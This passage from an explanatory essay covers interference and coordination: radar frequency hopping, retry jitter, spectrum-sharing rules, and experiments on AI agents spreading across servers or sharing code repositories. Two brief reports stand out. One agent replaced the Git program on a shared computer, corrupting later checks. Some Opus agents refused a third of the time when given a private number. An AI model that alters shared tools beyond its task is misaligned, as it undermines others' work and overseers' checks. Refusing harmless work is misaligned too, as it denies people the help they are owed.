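The researchers found the same pattern when they applied the formulas to simulated traffic. Frame hopping worked better in a narrow band, and chirp hopping worked far better in a wide one. With more than 20 interferers and less than 1.5 GHz of bandwidth, both methods failed more than half the time.

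### When several interferers add up

The near-zero figure for chirp hopping is too low because, as noted earlier, the formula checks each interferer separately. In this example, two radars' frames overlap by 1,000 chirps on average, so each interferer spoils about 28 of the victim's chirps. Four interferers together spoil about 110, which is over the limit, yet the formula predicts almost no lost frames. Adding up the spoiled chirps gives a loss of roughly 60% of the victim's frames, compared with about 18% under frame hopping. Ten interferers spoil about 260 chirps, so a chirp-hopping radar loses nearly every frame, while a frame-hopping radar loses about 38%. Adding up the spoiled chirps hardly changes the figures for frame hopping, because a single clash usually spoils several hundred chirps, which is already over the limit.

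Chirp hopping should still be the better choice if the band is wide enough, but the necessary width depends on how much damage the radar can tolerate. With ten interferers, a radar that can tolerate damage to 5% of its chirps needs a band about 8 GHz wide to keep the average damage within that limit. If it can tolerate 20%, about 1.9 GHz is enough. Bazzi and colleagues' advice to combine chirp hopping with a wide band is therefore sounder than their estimate of the necessary width.

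### The compass rule and shorter transmissions

The compass rule is meant to put the radars of oncoming cars on different frequencies. For example, front radars that face east might use one half of the band, and those that face west the other half. This removes many interferers, but Bazzi and colleagues found that on a highway with 150 cars per kilometre, a front radar still often had seven to nine interferers.

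The rule also halves the band in which each radar can hop, which roughly doubles the chance of a clash with each remaining interferer, so it reduces clashes only if it removes more than about half of the interferers. In the simulation it usually made failures more frequent. It works worst on a north–south road, where every front radar may end up in the same half of the band. It helped slightly for corner radars that hop every frame, but the researchers doubt that the gain justifies the extra complexity.

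Transmitting half as often works better and makes the time between failures about ten times as long. With ten interferers and frame hopping, the chance of three losses in a row falls from 0.056 to about 0.009. There are also half as many frames, so failures have fewer opportunities to occur. However, the radar observes the road half as often, and a failure leaves it blind for 154 milliseconds instead of 77.

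### Changing frequency only when there is interference

A radar that hops at random often leaves a good frequency for a bad one. Pause sensing and chirp counting avoid some of these moves because the radar keeps its frequency until it detects interference. Miccoli and colleagues call these methods collision avoidance and collision detection, meaning collisions between signals rather than cars.

The simulation modelled a highway with three lanes each way and 150 cars per kilometre. Every car had one front radar and four corner radars, and the front and corner radars used separate bands. The simulation counted every spoiled chirp in a frame, whichever radar had spoiled it, so it avoids the weakness in the earlier formula. It also used the more generous limit of 20%, so a front radar lost a frame only if at least 400 of its 2,000 chirps were spoiled.

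For front radars, chirp counting worked best in a narrow band, but pause sensing outperformed it in a wider one. Chirp hopping was the worst of the simpler methods in a narrow band but the best of all methods in a very wide one, even when the simulation added up the damage from interference.

Miccoli and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sensing methods to how readily the radar changes frequency. With chirp counting, it changes frequency only after losing a frame. This helps in a narrow band, where a random move is likely to lead to another occupied frequency. With pause sensing, the radar can move away from weak interference before it loses any frames, which helps when many frequencies are free.

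The settings matter too. Pause sensing worked well with a very low power threshold, but with a high one the radars rarely changed frequency and performed much like fixed-frequency radars. Chirp counting worked about equally well with any trigger up to 400 spoiled chirps. Above 400 it did much worse, because a radar could lose frame after frame without changing frequency.

Pause sensing also misses the pairs of front radars whose frames overlap most. In this simulation, a front radar's pauses are as long as its transmissions. If two front radars transmit at exactly the same times, they also pause at the same times, so neither detects the other.

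For corner radars, neither method performed nearly as well as chirp hopping. Their chirps are 1.5 GHz wide, so even a large band has few separate frequency ranges to move to. Pause sensing beat frame hopping only when the band was wider than 6 GHz, and it beat chirp counting only at 9 GHz.

### Radars that learn which frequencies work

With chirp counting, a radar acts only on its latest frame. It could also keep a record of how well each frequency has worked. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for High-Resolution Automotive FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance*, propose a method of this kind, which they call No-Regret Hopping. It works as follows:

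1. The radar starts with an equal probability of choosing each part of the band.
2. It sends a batch of chirps, drawing a frequency for each one from these probabilities, and measures how strong the echoes are compared with interference and noise.
3. It adds each result to a running score for that frequency. It first divides the result by the probability of choosing the frequency, so that rarely used frequencies are not undervalued.
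4. It raises the probabilities of frequencies with high scores, but keeps a small chance of trying every other frequency. It then returns to step 2.

"Regret" here is the gap between the radar's actual performance and what it would have achieved with the best single frequency, judged in hindsight. With A frequencies and T batches, the average regret per batch shrinks at least in proportion to

√(A log A / T)

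so a hundred times as many batches reduces the bound tenfold. This does not guarantee good reception. If every frequency is crowded, the best single frequency is also bad, and a radar can have little regret while it detects very little.

In simulations, radars that learned this way had less interference than radars that hopped at random. They also kept using several parts of the band. A radar that settled on one part could avoid interference completely, but the narrower bandwidth would reduce its range resolution.

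A later version, described in *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025), also learns when to start each chirp, and again did better than random choice. The model assumes that the same radars keep interfering with one another, but oncoming cars on a road soon pass. The radars in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) also learn from their own measurements, and choose both a frequency and a bandwidth. Over time they detect patterns of spectrum use that a single measurement would miss.

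### Back-off and jitter

Software engineers use randomness for a similar purpose. When a request to a server fails, the program that sent it usually tries again. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls such retries "selfish" because the program takes up more of the server's time to improve its own chances. Retries add to an overload, as on an ALOHA channel, and the effect multiplies when services call one another in a chain. With five layers and three tries at each, one customer request can become 3⁵ = 243 requests to the database at the end of the chain.

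The usual remedy is exponential back-off, in which a program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. This may not be enough, because programs that failed at the same moment will wait equally long and retry together. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that they retry at different times. In *Jitter*, Brooker (2015) describes randomness as "a way to prevent systematically doing the wrong thing" when there is too little information to do the right thing.

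The delays need to differ between machines, but they can be predictable. For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine its own delay and keeps it the same every time. The jobs still spread out, and engineers can more easily recognise the pattern if an overload recurs.

The standard advice is to add random jitter to retry delays, but many programmers seem not to follow it. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) searched 200 popular open-source Python projects and found 113 retry settings in production code. Only one randomised its delay, and 35 had no delay. The sample is skewed because one project supplied 23 of the settings, and the search also missed many others.

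### Why jitter cannot fix a lasting overload

Back-off and jitter move requests to a later time, which helps only if the server has capacity to spare by then. Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025), in *RetryGuard*, model a server that can handle μ requests per second but receives λ new ones, where λ is larger than μ. If programs try each request up to k times, the chance that any one attempt fails is

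(1 − μ/λ)^(1/k)

A request is lost only if all k attempts fail. If a server can handle μ requests per second and receives λ new ones, where λ is greater than μ, the share of lost requests is 1 − μ/λ, however many attempts the programs make. For example, a server that can handle 100 requests per second and receives 125 new ones will lose 20% of them with or without retries. However, allowing up to three attempts per request raises the total traffic from 125 to about 241 requests per second.

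Tests on Amazon's cloud fit this model. While a database was overloaded, one of Amazon's standard retry settings, which includes back-off and jitter, led to 1.08 retries per request. RetryGuard, which switches retries off during a long overload, led to 0.05. The share of rejected requests was almost the same, at 19.4% with the standard setting and 18.8% with RetryGuard, but the extra retries increased delays and costs.

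Back-off can still help in a long overload if it makes programs send less work overall. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, explains that a small group of programs that each finish one request before starting the next will send fewer requests if they wait longer, but a million customers who each visit a website once a day will not, because a new customer does not know that others are waiting. AI agents could fall into either group. An agent that works through a list of tasks one by one slows down when it has to wait, but a company that starts a new agent for every customer request keeps adding load however long each agent waits.

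Spare capacity may not be enough either. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, each running at half its capacity before any failures. When three of them began rejecting 60% of their requests, retries with back-off and jitter lowered the share of customer requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%. When only one service was failing, retries lowered it from 71.7% to 61.0%. The researchers attribute these drops to retries taking queue places from new requests and using processing time on attempts that failed again.

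### Nine agents and two servers

Ezaki and colleagues also used the recovered-server test described earlier to see whether AI agents that could not communicate would spread out. They scripted the early rounds so that nine agents each had one unfinished job and one last chance to complete it. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two, so the group could complete eight of the nine.

The official report was outdated, but all nine agents saw the record showing that A was working again. They were also told in their instructions that a recovered server would stay available. Each agent was trying to complete its own job and couldn't see what the others chose.

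If all nine agents choose A, they complete six jobs and leave B idle. An agent that expects the others to choose A should choose B, where it is certain to succeed, instead of A, where its chance is six in nine. But if too many agents reason this way, they overload B.

If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability, the best probability is 0.74, which gives an average of 7.40 completed jobs. Choosing by a fair coin flip would give an average of about 6.4, because it sends too many agents to the smaller server. The group completes all eight jobs only when six or seven agents choose A, which happens about 54% of the time even at the best probability.

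None of the five models reached 7.40 jobs after seeing the record. Agents built on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to A, so they completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents sent about two-thirds of their requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine of them were competing did not solve the problem. Haiku agents still all chose A, and Luna agents became more likely to choose A with one version of the report and less likely with another.

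### Giving each agent a different number

The researchers then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's input, without telling the agents what it was for. All nine agents in a group received the same number in one version and different numbers in another. Each version had 24 groups, and the table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
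|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol and Gemini agents did considerably better when their numbers differed. Different numbers changed how the agents' choices were distributed within each group, but not how often they chose A overall. Sol agents sent 158 of 216 requests to A when their numbers differed and 160 when they were the same. With different numbers, 9 of the 24 Sol groups completed all eight jobs, compared with none when the numbers were the same.

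In an earlier test with Sol, agents with a number below 0.7 never chose B, while two-thirds of those with a higher number did. If agents choose this way and all nine have the same high number, most of them choose B, which can process only two jobs. This happened in 7 of the 24 groups with a common number, and those groups completed only two to four jobs.

A random number does not reliably reduce interference for every model. Haiku agents ignored the numbers, and Luna agents made almost no use of them. Opus agents were not part of this comparison, but in the five-model test they refused to answer a third of the time when their input contained a private number, and completed 5.71 jobs on average.

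### Asking agents to choose at random

A simpler idea is to tell agents to choose at random. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested this with groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent decided whether to take part in an activity, and the goal was for about a third of the group to do so.

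When each agent received its own random number, it took part if the number was below one third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers from three models. The groups then performed about as well as groups whose members chose independently at random.

Many agents also used an identifier, a long string of digits and letters, as if it were a random number. This worked when each agent had its own random identifier. When GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash agents shared one, about 90% of groups chose unanimously, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The agents still took part about a third of the time on average, so checking one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem.

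Identifiers can cause trouble even when each one is different. One common type begins with its creation time, so identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Agents given these identifiers took part more than 90% of the time, because the shared digits made every identifier look like a low number.

The researchers then told each agent to take part independently with probability one third. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous. Without any identifier, Sol agents took part only 3% of the time and Gemini agents never did. Many of these agents apparently needed something in their input to base a random choice on. The instruction did not provide this, but giving each agent a separate random number did.

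### When there is room to spread out

Crowding does not always waste capacity. Suppose that n agents each have one job, that servers A and B can process a and b jobs per round, and that h rounds remain. If everyone keeps choosing A, the number of jobs that the group could have completed but did not is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

In the main experiment, the formula gives a loss of 8 − 6 = 2. With only six jobs, or with one more round, the loss is zero because A can process everything. Ezaki and colleagues tested these cases and one in which A could process only three jobs. Haiku agents always chose A, and their losses matched the formula exactly.

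Spreading out can recover only jobs that another server has room for. If B had also been full, different numbers would have changed which agents were refused but not how many. Radars in a crowded band and programs that retry during a long overload face the same limit.

Even when servers have room, random choice leaves some of it unused. In another test, the researchers told agents with a random number below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A. Sol and Haiku agents followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, slightly above the expected 7.40 because the draws happened to be favourable. They fell short of the maximum of eight because the number of agents with a low draw varied from group to group. To fill both servers every time, someone would have had to assign particular agents to B.

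## Coordination protocols and rules for sharing a channel

A coordination protocol is a common rule or an exchange of messages that determines who uses which part of a channel and when. It can use capacity that random choice leaves idle, but people have to agree on it first. The proposals for radar differ mainly in how much agreement they need.

### Conventions set at the factory

A protocol can work without messages if all manufacturers build their radars to the same convention. The convention could set the polarization, which is the direction in which a radio wave's electric field oscillates. An antenna picks up very little of a wave polarized at right angles to the antenna's own polarization. If every manufacturer tilts the antennas of its front radars 45 degrees to the same side, the antennas of two cars facing each other are mirror images and therefore perpendicular. Each radar still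 receives its own echoes, which mostly keep their polarization. Buller and colleagues estimate that this convention reduces interference by 10 to 15 dB. Some radars for adaptive cruise control already follow it.

Where interference is much stronger than the radar's own noise, a 10 to 15 dB improvement multiplies the range by 1.8 to 2.4, because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance. In the same study's collision-warning simulation, continuous tracking would then begin at about 37 to 50 metres instead of 21, still far short of the 196 metres without interference.

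Bazzi and colleagues doubt that radars would gain even this much. Bumpers tend to rotate the polarization of signals that pass through them, and the polarization of a signal from the side may not be at right angles to the receiver's. Manufacturers also save money by using the same antennas for front, rear and corner radars. The benefit shrinks if some manufacturers choose another convention. Against a radar with circular polarization, whose field rotates as the wave travels, a tilted antenna cuts interference by only 3 dB, or half.

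Separate bands for front and rear radars would reduce interference far more. Buller and colleagues estimate that dividing the spectrum from 76 to 81 GHz between them would cut interference between the two groups by 60 to 80 dB. That is enough even for the worst case in their study, an excess of nearly 50 dB at a rear-facing radar. Front radars with only half the band would interfere with one another twice as much, but this 3 dB rise would shorten their range by only about 16% where interference dominates. Unlike the compass rule, the split works whichever way the road runs, but it does not reduce interference between oncoming front radars, which still share a band.

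Buller and colleagues estimate that a radar in oncoming traffic needs to suppress interference by roughly 40 dB, because the interference is about 30 dB stronger than the reference echo and reliable detection takes another 10 dB. Polarization provides at most 15 dB of this. The study attributes 5 to 10 dB to antennas that focus reception in a narrow direction, 10 dB to a narrower receiver bandwidth, and 3 to 20 dB to repairing spoiled data. If all these effects simply added up, they would total 28 to 55 dB. A shared polarization convention is therefore useful mainly as an addition to what each manufacturer can do alone.

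### Listening before transmitting

Under listen-before-talk, a device that finds the channel busy waits for a random time before trying again. Wi-Fi works this way, and some radars already use a similar rule. CEPT's *ECC Report 350* describes a type of ground-based imaging radar, operating between 77 and 78 GHz, that detects other signals and avoids them.

A device that listens before transmitting can hear only the signals that reach its own position. Suppose two phones are on opposite sides of a building and an access point on the roof can hear both. Neither phone hears the other, so both transmit at once and the access point can read neither. Engineers call this the hidden-transmitter problem. It affects radars less because a radar's transmitter and receiver are in the same place, so the radar can hear the signals that would spoil its measurement.

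The problem returns when radars transmit at unequal power. The long-range front radar modelled by Buller and colleagues has ten times the transmitting power of the short-range rear radar. Signals between the two weaken equally in both directions, so the front radar receives the rear radar's signal 10 dB more weakly than the rear radar receives the front radar's. The front radar may therefore find the channel free and then drown out the rear radar.

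Radio signals also take time to arrive. Miccoli and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of listen-before-talk for radar assumed no propagation delay, as if all the radars were in the same place. This makes the method look better than it is. Take two identical radars 100 metres apart, each of which reports a ghost if the other's chirp arrives within about a microsecond after the start of its own. The signal takes a third of a microsecond to cross the gap, so if the two radars start closer together than that, neither can hear the other before transmitting. With no delay, this would account for none of the start times that would produce a ghost. At 100 metres it accounts for nearly two-thirds of them, and at 150 metres for almost all.

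Radars that start at random times rarely start this close together. Close starts become more common when listen-before-talk makes several radars wait for the same transmission to end. Random waiting times help if they differ by more than the propagation delay.

A radar also detects nothing while it waits to transmit. The front radars in the example by Bazzi and colleagues transmit half the time, so only two can take turns on one frequency. A 3 GHz band has room for 20 separate 150 MHz chirps, so at most 40 such radars can share it within range of one another. Buller and colleagues warn that listening first may work in light traffic but greatly degrade performance in heavy traffic.

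A common rule for listening would have to specify how strong a signal must be for the channel to count as busy, and how long a radar must wait. Bazzi and colleagues note that every study of the method assumes identical radars, although real ones probably differ in the bandwidth and length of their chirps. A radar that never listens also gains an advantage, because it can transmit at any time while the others wait for it to finish.

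### Messages between cars

Radars that exchange messages can agree on start times in advance. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden proposed such a scheme, RadCom, in *Radar Communication for Combating Mutual Interference of FMCW Radars*. An extended version by Aydogdu, Keskin and colleagues (2019), in *RadChat*, works as follows:

1. Each radar reserves 40 MHz of its 1 GHz band for messages and uses the rest for chirps.
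2. All cars synchronise their clocks by GPS and divide each 20-millisecond frame into ten slots. A radar sends its 99 chirps in one slot and stays silent in the other nine.
3. In the slot before its own, the radar listens to the message channel. If the channel is free for 10 microseconds, the radar broadcasts its planned start time. If not, it waits for a random time and tries again.
4. A radar that receives a conflicting start time picks one that no neighbour has announced.

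Several radars can share a slot if they stagger their starts by at least 2.08 microseconds, because each radar then filters out the others' chirps. A chirp lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves room for nine staggered starts. The protocol allows only seven per slot, so the ten slots can hold 70 radars.

Cars that have not met before may number their slots differently, so each message includes the sender's numbering and its strength, which rises as more cars adopt it. A car that receives a message with a stronger numbering switches to it. This lets two groups of cars merge without switching back and forth.

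In simulations of RadCom, 40 vehicles took at most 5 milliseconds to settle their start times. With two cars, false alarms disappeared, although the researchers expected a few in more runs. Reserving 40 MHz for messages raised the largest distance error from 6.9 to 8.5 centimetres, which hardly matters on a road.

With 70 vehicles using RadChat, the probability of interference fell more than 25-fold after one frame and dropped below one in a thousand within 200 milliseconds, or within 80 milliseconds when the radars chose their waiting times from a wider range. In 80 milliseconds, two cars driving towards each other at 130 km/h each get about 6 metres closer.

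These results depend on accurate clocks. Timing errors of up to 1.2 microseconds did little harm, but larger ones left high, persistent interference. A car that loses its GPS signal in a tunnel would have to keep time this accurately by itself, and the ECC suspected that interference would be worst in tunnels.

A radar also cannot receive messages while transmitting chirps, so RadChat works only if radars transmit for less than a third of the time. Bazzi and colleagues' front radars exceed that limit and would need separate communication hardware.

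The scheme also needs nearly all cars to take part. Aydogdu and colleagues found that its benefits shrink very quickly when some do not. By their formula, a radar outside the scheme interferes with about 2% of another radar's frames. With 70 cars and no scheme, about three-quarters of a radar's frames have some interference. If half the cars join, a member still has interference in about 52% of its frames. If all but seven join, that falls to 14%.

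A radar gains nothing by staying out of the scheme, because the participating radars do not know when it will transmit and cannot avoid it. This is an advantage over listen-before-talk. But the first carmaker to install the scheme would pay for it and get almost no benefit until others followed. Members could also cheat, because the published algorithm does not check whether messages are true. A radar that announced a false strength could make its neighbours adopt its numbering.

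### A central controller

A controller that knows every radar's position could assign frequencies and times directly. Bazzi and colleagues list three such proposals from 2016 to 2020. A controller can account for transmitters that a given car cannot detect, and it can plan ahead for cars that are about to meet. But every car needs a connection to it, and someone has to run it. If the controller or the connection fails, all the cars that depend on it lose their assignments at once and need a fallback such as frequency hopping. Pan and colleagues cite the limitations of central and message-based schemes as a reason to let each radar learn for itself.

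Central control already works for slower-moving users. In the United States, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service shares the band from 3,550 to 3,700 MHz between naval radars, holders of paid licences and everyone else, in that order of priority. A base station may transmit only with permission from an automated database, which stores its location and calculates how much interference it would cause. When coastal sensors detect a naval radar, the database has five minutes to move other users to another frequency or shut them off.

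The central authority also solves the hidden-transmitter problem here, because a base station can avoid interfering with the navy's radar without detecting it. The regulator can penalise anyone who ignores the rule. But the database is far too slow for car radar, because a car at 130 km/h travels almost 11 kilometres in five minutes.

### Wi-Fi and mobile networks in one band

Wi-Fi devices take turns by listening for a clear channel before they transmit, whereas a mobile network's base station normally schedules all transmissions in spectrum that its operator has licensed. When mobile operators wanted to use the unlicensed 5 GHz band as well, the two systems needed a common rule, because a base station that transmitted on its own schedule could have kept nearby Wi-Fi devices waiting indefinitely.

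3GPP, the body that sets standards for mobile networks, responded with licensed-assisted access (LAA), in which the base station also has to listen before it transmits. *Modeling, Simulation and Fairness Analysis of Wi-Fi and Unlicensed LTE Coexistence* (2018) gives the fairness rule that 3GPP adopted: a mobile network should affect an existing Wi-Fi network no more than another Wi-Fi network on the same channel would. To test this, researchers measure speed and delay with two Wi-Fi networks side by side, then replace one with a mobile network and check whether the remaining Wi-Fi network has lower speed or longer delay.

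Results conflict on whether Licensed-Assisted Access (LAA) meets the fairness rule. In simulations reported in *Licensed-Assisted Access to Unlicensed Spectrum in LTE Release 13* (2016), replacing a neighbouring Wi-Fi network with an LAA network made Wi-Fi faster and reduced failed voice calls. But several other contributors to the 3GPP study found that LAA could significantly degrade Wi-Fi. Mehrnoush and Roy (2018), in *On the Fairness of Wi-Fi and LTE-LAA Coexistence*, showed that LAA meets the rule with some settings and breaks it with others. *ORLA/OLAA* (2018), which proposes an alternative, also questions whether standard LAA meets the rule.

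An agreement to listen before transmitting therefore doesn't ensure that networks share a channel fairly. If two networks win the channel equally often, but one keeps it for 8 milliseconds each time and the other for 2, the first gets 80% of their combined airtime even though both follow the same access rule. The test also compares a mobile network's effect only with that of an extra Wi-Fi network. If the extra Wi-Fi network would slow everyone down badly, a mobile network could slow them down just as much and still pass.

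### When selfish users can share

The mobile industry's rule came from a standards body. In *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands* (2007), Etkin, Parekh and Tse asked whether users who care only about their own data rates could follow a sharing rule that nobody enforces. In their model, each user chooses how to spread its transmit power over the band and treats the others' signals as noise.

Take two identical systems, each with 100 times as much power as there is noise in the band. A quarter of each system's power reaches the other's receiver. If both use the whole band, each achieves a data rate, in bits per second per hertz, of

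log₂(1 + 100/(1 + 25)) = 2.28

If they each take half the band and concentrate their power there, the rate is

½ log₂(1 + 200) = 3.83

Both systems do much better when each keeps to its own half of the band than when both use all of it. But if one keeps to its half, the other does best by also putting some of its power into that half, which raises its own rate to 4.14 and lowers the first system's to 1.74. In a single encounter, each system therefore has an incentive to break the agreement. Using the whole band is stable because neither system can then do better by changing alone.

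The outcome can change if the systems interact repeatedly. Suppose each permanently stops sharing once the other cheats. A system that cheats then gains 0.32 in one round but loses 1.55 in every later one. In this example, honesty is the better strategy if the chance of another round is above about 17%. Etkin, Parekh and Tse show that such threats can make efficient and fair sharing stable in many cases.

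For the threat of retaliation to deter cheating, users have to notice the cheating and meet the same users again. Neighbouring Wi-Fi networks may share a band for years, but two oncoming cars usually meet once, for a few seconds. Drivers and carmakers therefore have little to fear from retaliation on the road, so regulators probably need to enforce radar rules when they approve the equipment. AI agents could retaliate against cheats only if they could recognise them later.

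### More spectrum instead of more rules

A larger channel reduces interference even when its users do not cooperate. In April 2026 the European Union adopted a decision on the use of frequencies between 116 and 260 GHz. That range includes frequencies around 140 GHz, where the automotive sector is proposing a large new band for radar, according to Bazzi and colleagues.

In their failure model, with ten interferers and a new random frequency for every frame, doubling the band from 3 to 6 GHz reduces the chance of losing three frames in a row from 0.056 to 0.009. Widening the band also doesn't depend on a rule that someone could gain by ignoring.

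But new spectrum requires regulatory approval and new hardware, and existing cars keep their old radars. Engineers may also use the extra bandwidth for finer resolution instead of less interference. The corner radars in Bazzi and colleagues' model use chirps 1.5 GHz wide to resolve 10 centimetres, so two of them fill 3 GHz. For AI agents, the equivalent is more server capacity, such as GitHub's plan for thirty times its earlier level, which helps with queues but doesn't address false content.

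### Central and independent teams of AI agents

The trade-off between central control and independence also arises in teams of AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In independent teams, the agents worked without contact and a program joined their answers. In decentralised teams, all the agents discussed the task with one another. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some direct discussion. Each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent.

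| Team | Extra work for coordination | Financial analysis | Software repair | Crafting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | +57% | −15% | −70% |
| Decentralised | 263% | +75% | −5% | −42% |
| Central | 285% | +81% | −3% | −50% |
| Hybrid | 515% | +73% | −2% | −39% |

The last three columns show the change in performance compared with a single agent. Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately. In the crafting game, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. Central teams assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

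The researchers also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for central teams. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed at about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. In the statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for matching a team's organisation to its task than for the claim that central control prevents most failures.

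Later studies give more support to letting agents organise themselves. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) tested eight protocols, from a central coordinator to full autonomy, with 4 to 256 agents. Among strong models, the choice of protocol changed quality by 44%, while the choice of model changed it by about 14%. Quality did not fall significantly as the groups grew. But weaker models did better with a fixed structure.

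In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents learned to bid for the next turn. On one crafting task they scored 41.5, compared with 25.4 for the best alternative way of choosing who acts. The agents learned their other skills in the same training, which may have favoured the bidding method.

Teams like these work towards a common goal, whereas agents that meet on a website or in a queue usually work for different people and may have no information about one another, just as the radars of passing cars have none. Code repositories offer better evidence about these agents.

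### Locks in a shared code repository

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, usually with Git, a program that records changes and combines several people's work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies a simple case of the problem, in which two programmers each give their own agent a task. The tasks are compatible, but each agent knows only its own task, and their changes may still clash.

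Agents often work in the same repository at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 33,596 changes proposed by agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's. When researchers tried to combine pairs of overlapping changes, 41.7% of pairs from different kinds of agent conflicted, compared with 19.8% of pairs from the same kind. Within the same repositories, the difference shrank to 43% against 28% and could be due to chance, so these results are not evidence that mixing kinds of agent makes conflicts worse.

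Conflicts can also spoil what agents observe. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which an agent replaced the Git program on a shared computer. Later checks in the same run used the altered program, so their results depended on a change unrelated to the code they were checking.

The usual protection is a lock, a marker that an agent uses to reserve a task or file. Anthropic describes a project in which copies of Claude worked in parallel to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and removed its lock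 (InfoQ, 2026).

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported worse results with locks, according to Willison (2026). Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the coordination file without taking one. The difference may be that Anthropic's agents locked separate tasks, while Cursor's seem to have queued for one shared file, which was a single point of failure.

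Cursor then let agents read freely but rejected any edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor finally divided the agents into planners and workers, which restored some central control.

Software engineers' standard remedy for agents that fail while holding a lock is a lease, a lock that expires by itself so that a failed agent cannot block the others forever. A slow agent might still write after its lease expires, so each lease has a higher number than the last, and the repository rejects changes that carry an old number. *Claim Plane* (2026) combines leases and numbering for coding agents and enforces them in software instead of relying on the agents to follow the rules.

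A follow-up study with the same main title, *Claim Plane* (2026), tested advance checks in 360 runs on 30 pairs of programming tasks. On tasks likely to conflict, cautious checks before any writing made parallel agents as reliable as agents that worked one after another. However, the agents did less work in parallel, because the checks hold them back when their tasks might clash.

Warnings sent after a change require less overhead but may come too late. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that agents work in seconds, so another agent may already have built on the old version by the time a warning arrives. It proposes instead giving agents separate parts of the code from the start and fixing the order in which to combine their work. The time that information takes to arrive limits what an agent can learn by watching the others, much as propagation delay does in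 radar.

Agents can also coordinate through a shared record without a central server. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) describes grite, a tool that stores a log of claims and changes inside Git. Every agent has a copy, and the copies eventually become identical. In tests by Sarkar, who developed the tool, the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. Some agents could still wait a very long time for a lock, but the log made such problems visible.

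### Gossip between agents

A shared log works for one project, but a large and changing population of agents may have no common place to record its plans. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, propose gossip protocols, which large databases already use to keep their computers informed about one another. Each agent regularly picks another at random and exchanges news with it. If I of N agents know something, the number grows at the rate

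βI(1 − I/N)

where β is the number of useful contacts per agent per round. With one such contact per round, news that starts with one agent reaches all but one of 1,000 agents in about 14 rounds. For a million agents it takes about 28. No agent has to talk to more than a few others, and the failure of any one of them hardly matters.

The delay is a serious limitation when conditions change quickly. If a server's queue changes every round, a report that is 14 rounds old is of little use. Gossip also spreads false claims as fast as true ones. Khan and colleagues, whose paper mainly sets out a research agenda, list trust and outdated information among the unsolved problems.

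Even accurate gossip can cause crowding, as happened in the server experiment when all 16 agents acted on the same report. Spreading the news slowly may reduce this risk, because agents that hear it at different times will not all react at once.

### Agents that identify themselves to websites

A website can act as the central controller, so agents do not need to coordinate with one another. Under a common web standard, a site that receives too many requests can refuse one and specify how long to wait before trying again. If it gives every agent the same waiting time, the agents still need to add jitter.

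To divide its capacity fairly, the site must also identify its visitors. The oldest convention is robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. Compliance is voluntary, and a visitor can also claim to be a different program or an ordinary browser.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group on a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs each request with a matching secret key. The site can then check which company sent the request. It could give each company a quota, so that no company gets a larger share by starting more agents. It could also keep a record of which companies broke its rules. Remembering past violations is one of the conditions for selfish users to keep sharing.

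A signature shows where a request came from but not whether the agent will behave well. The companies that would gain most from ignoring a quota also have the least reason to sign. An unsigned agent that is mistaken for a person escapes the limit, while agents that identify themselves may have to wait. A site could close this loophole by blocking every unsigned visitor, but it would also turn away people, because their browsers do not sign requests.

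## Detecting that an input has been degraded

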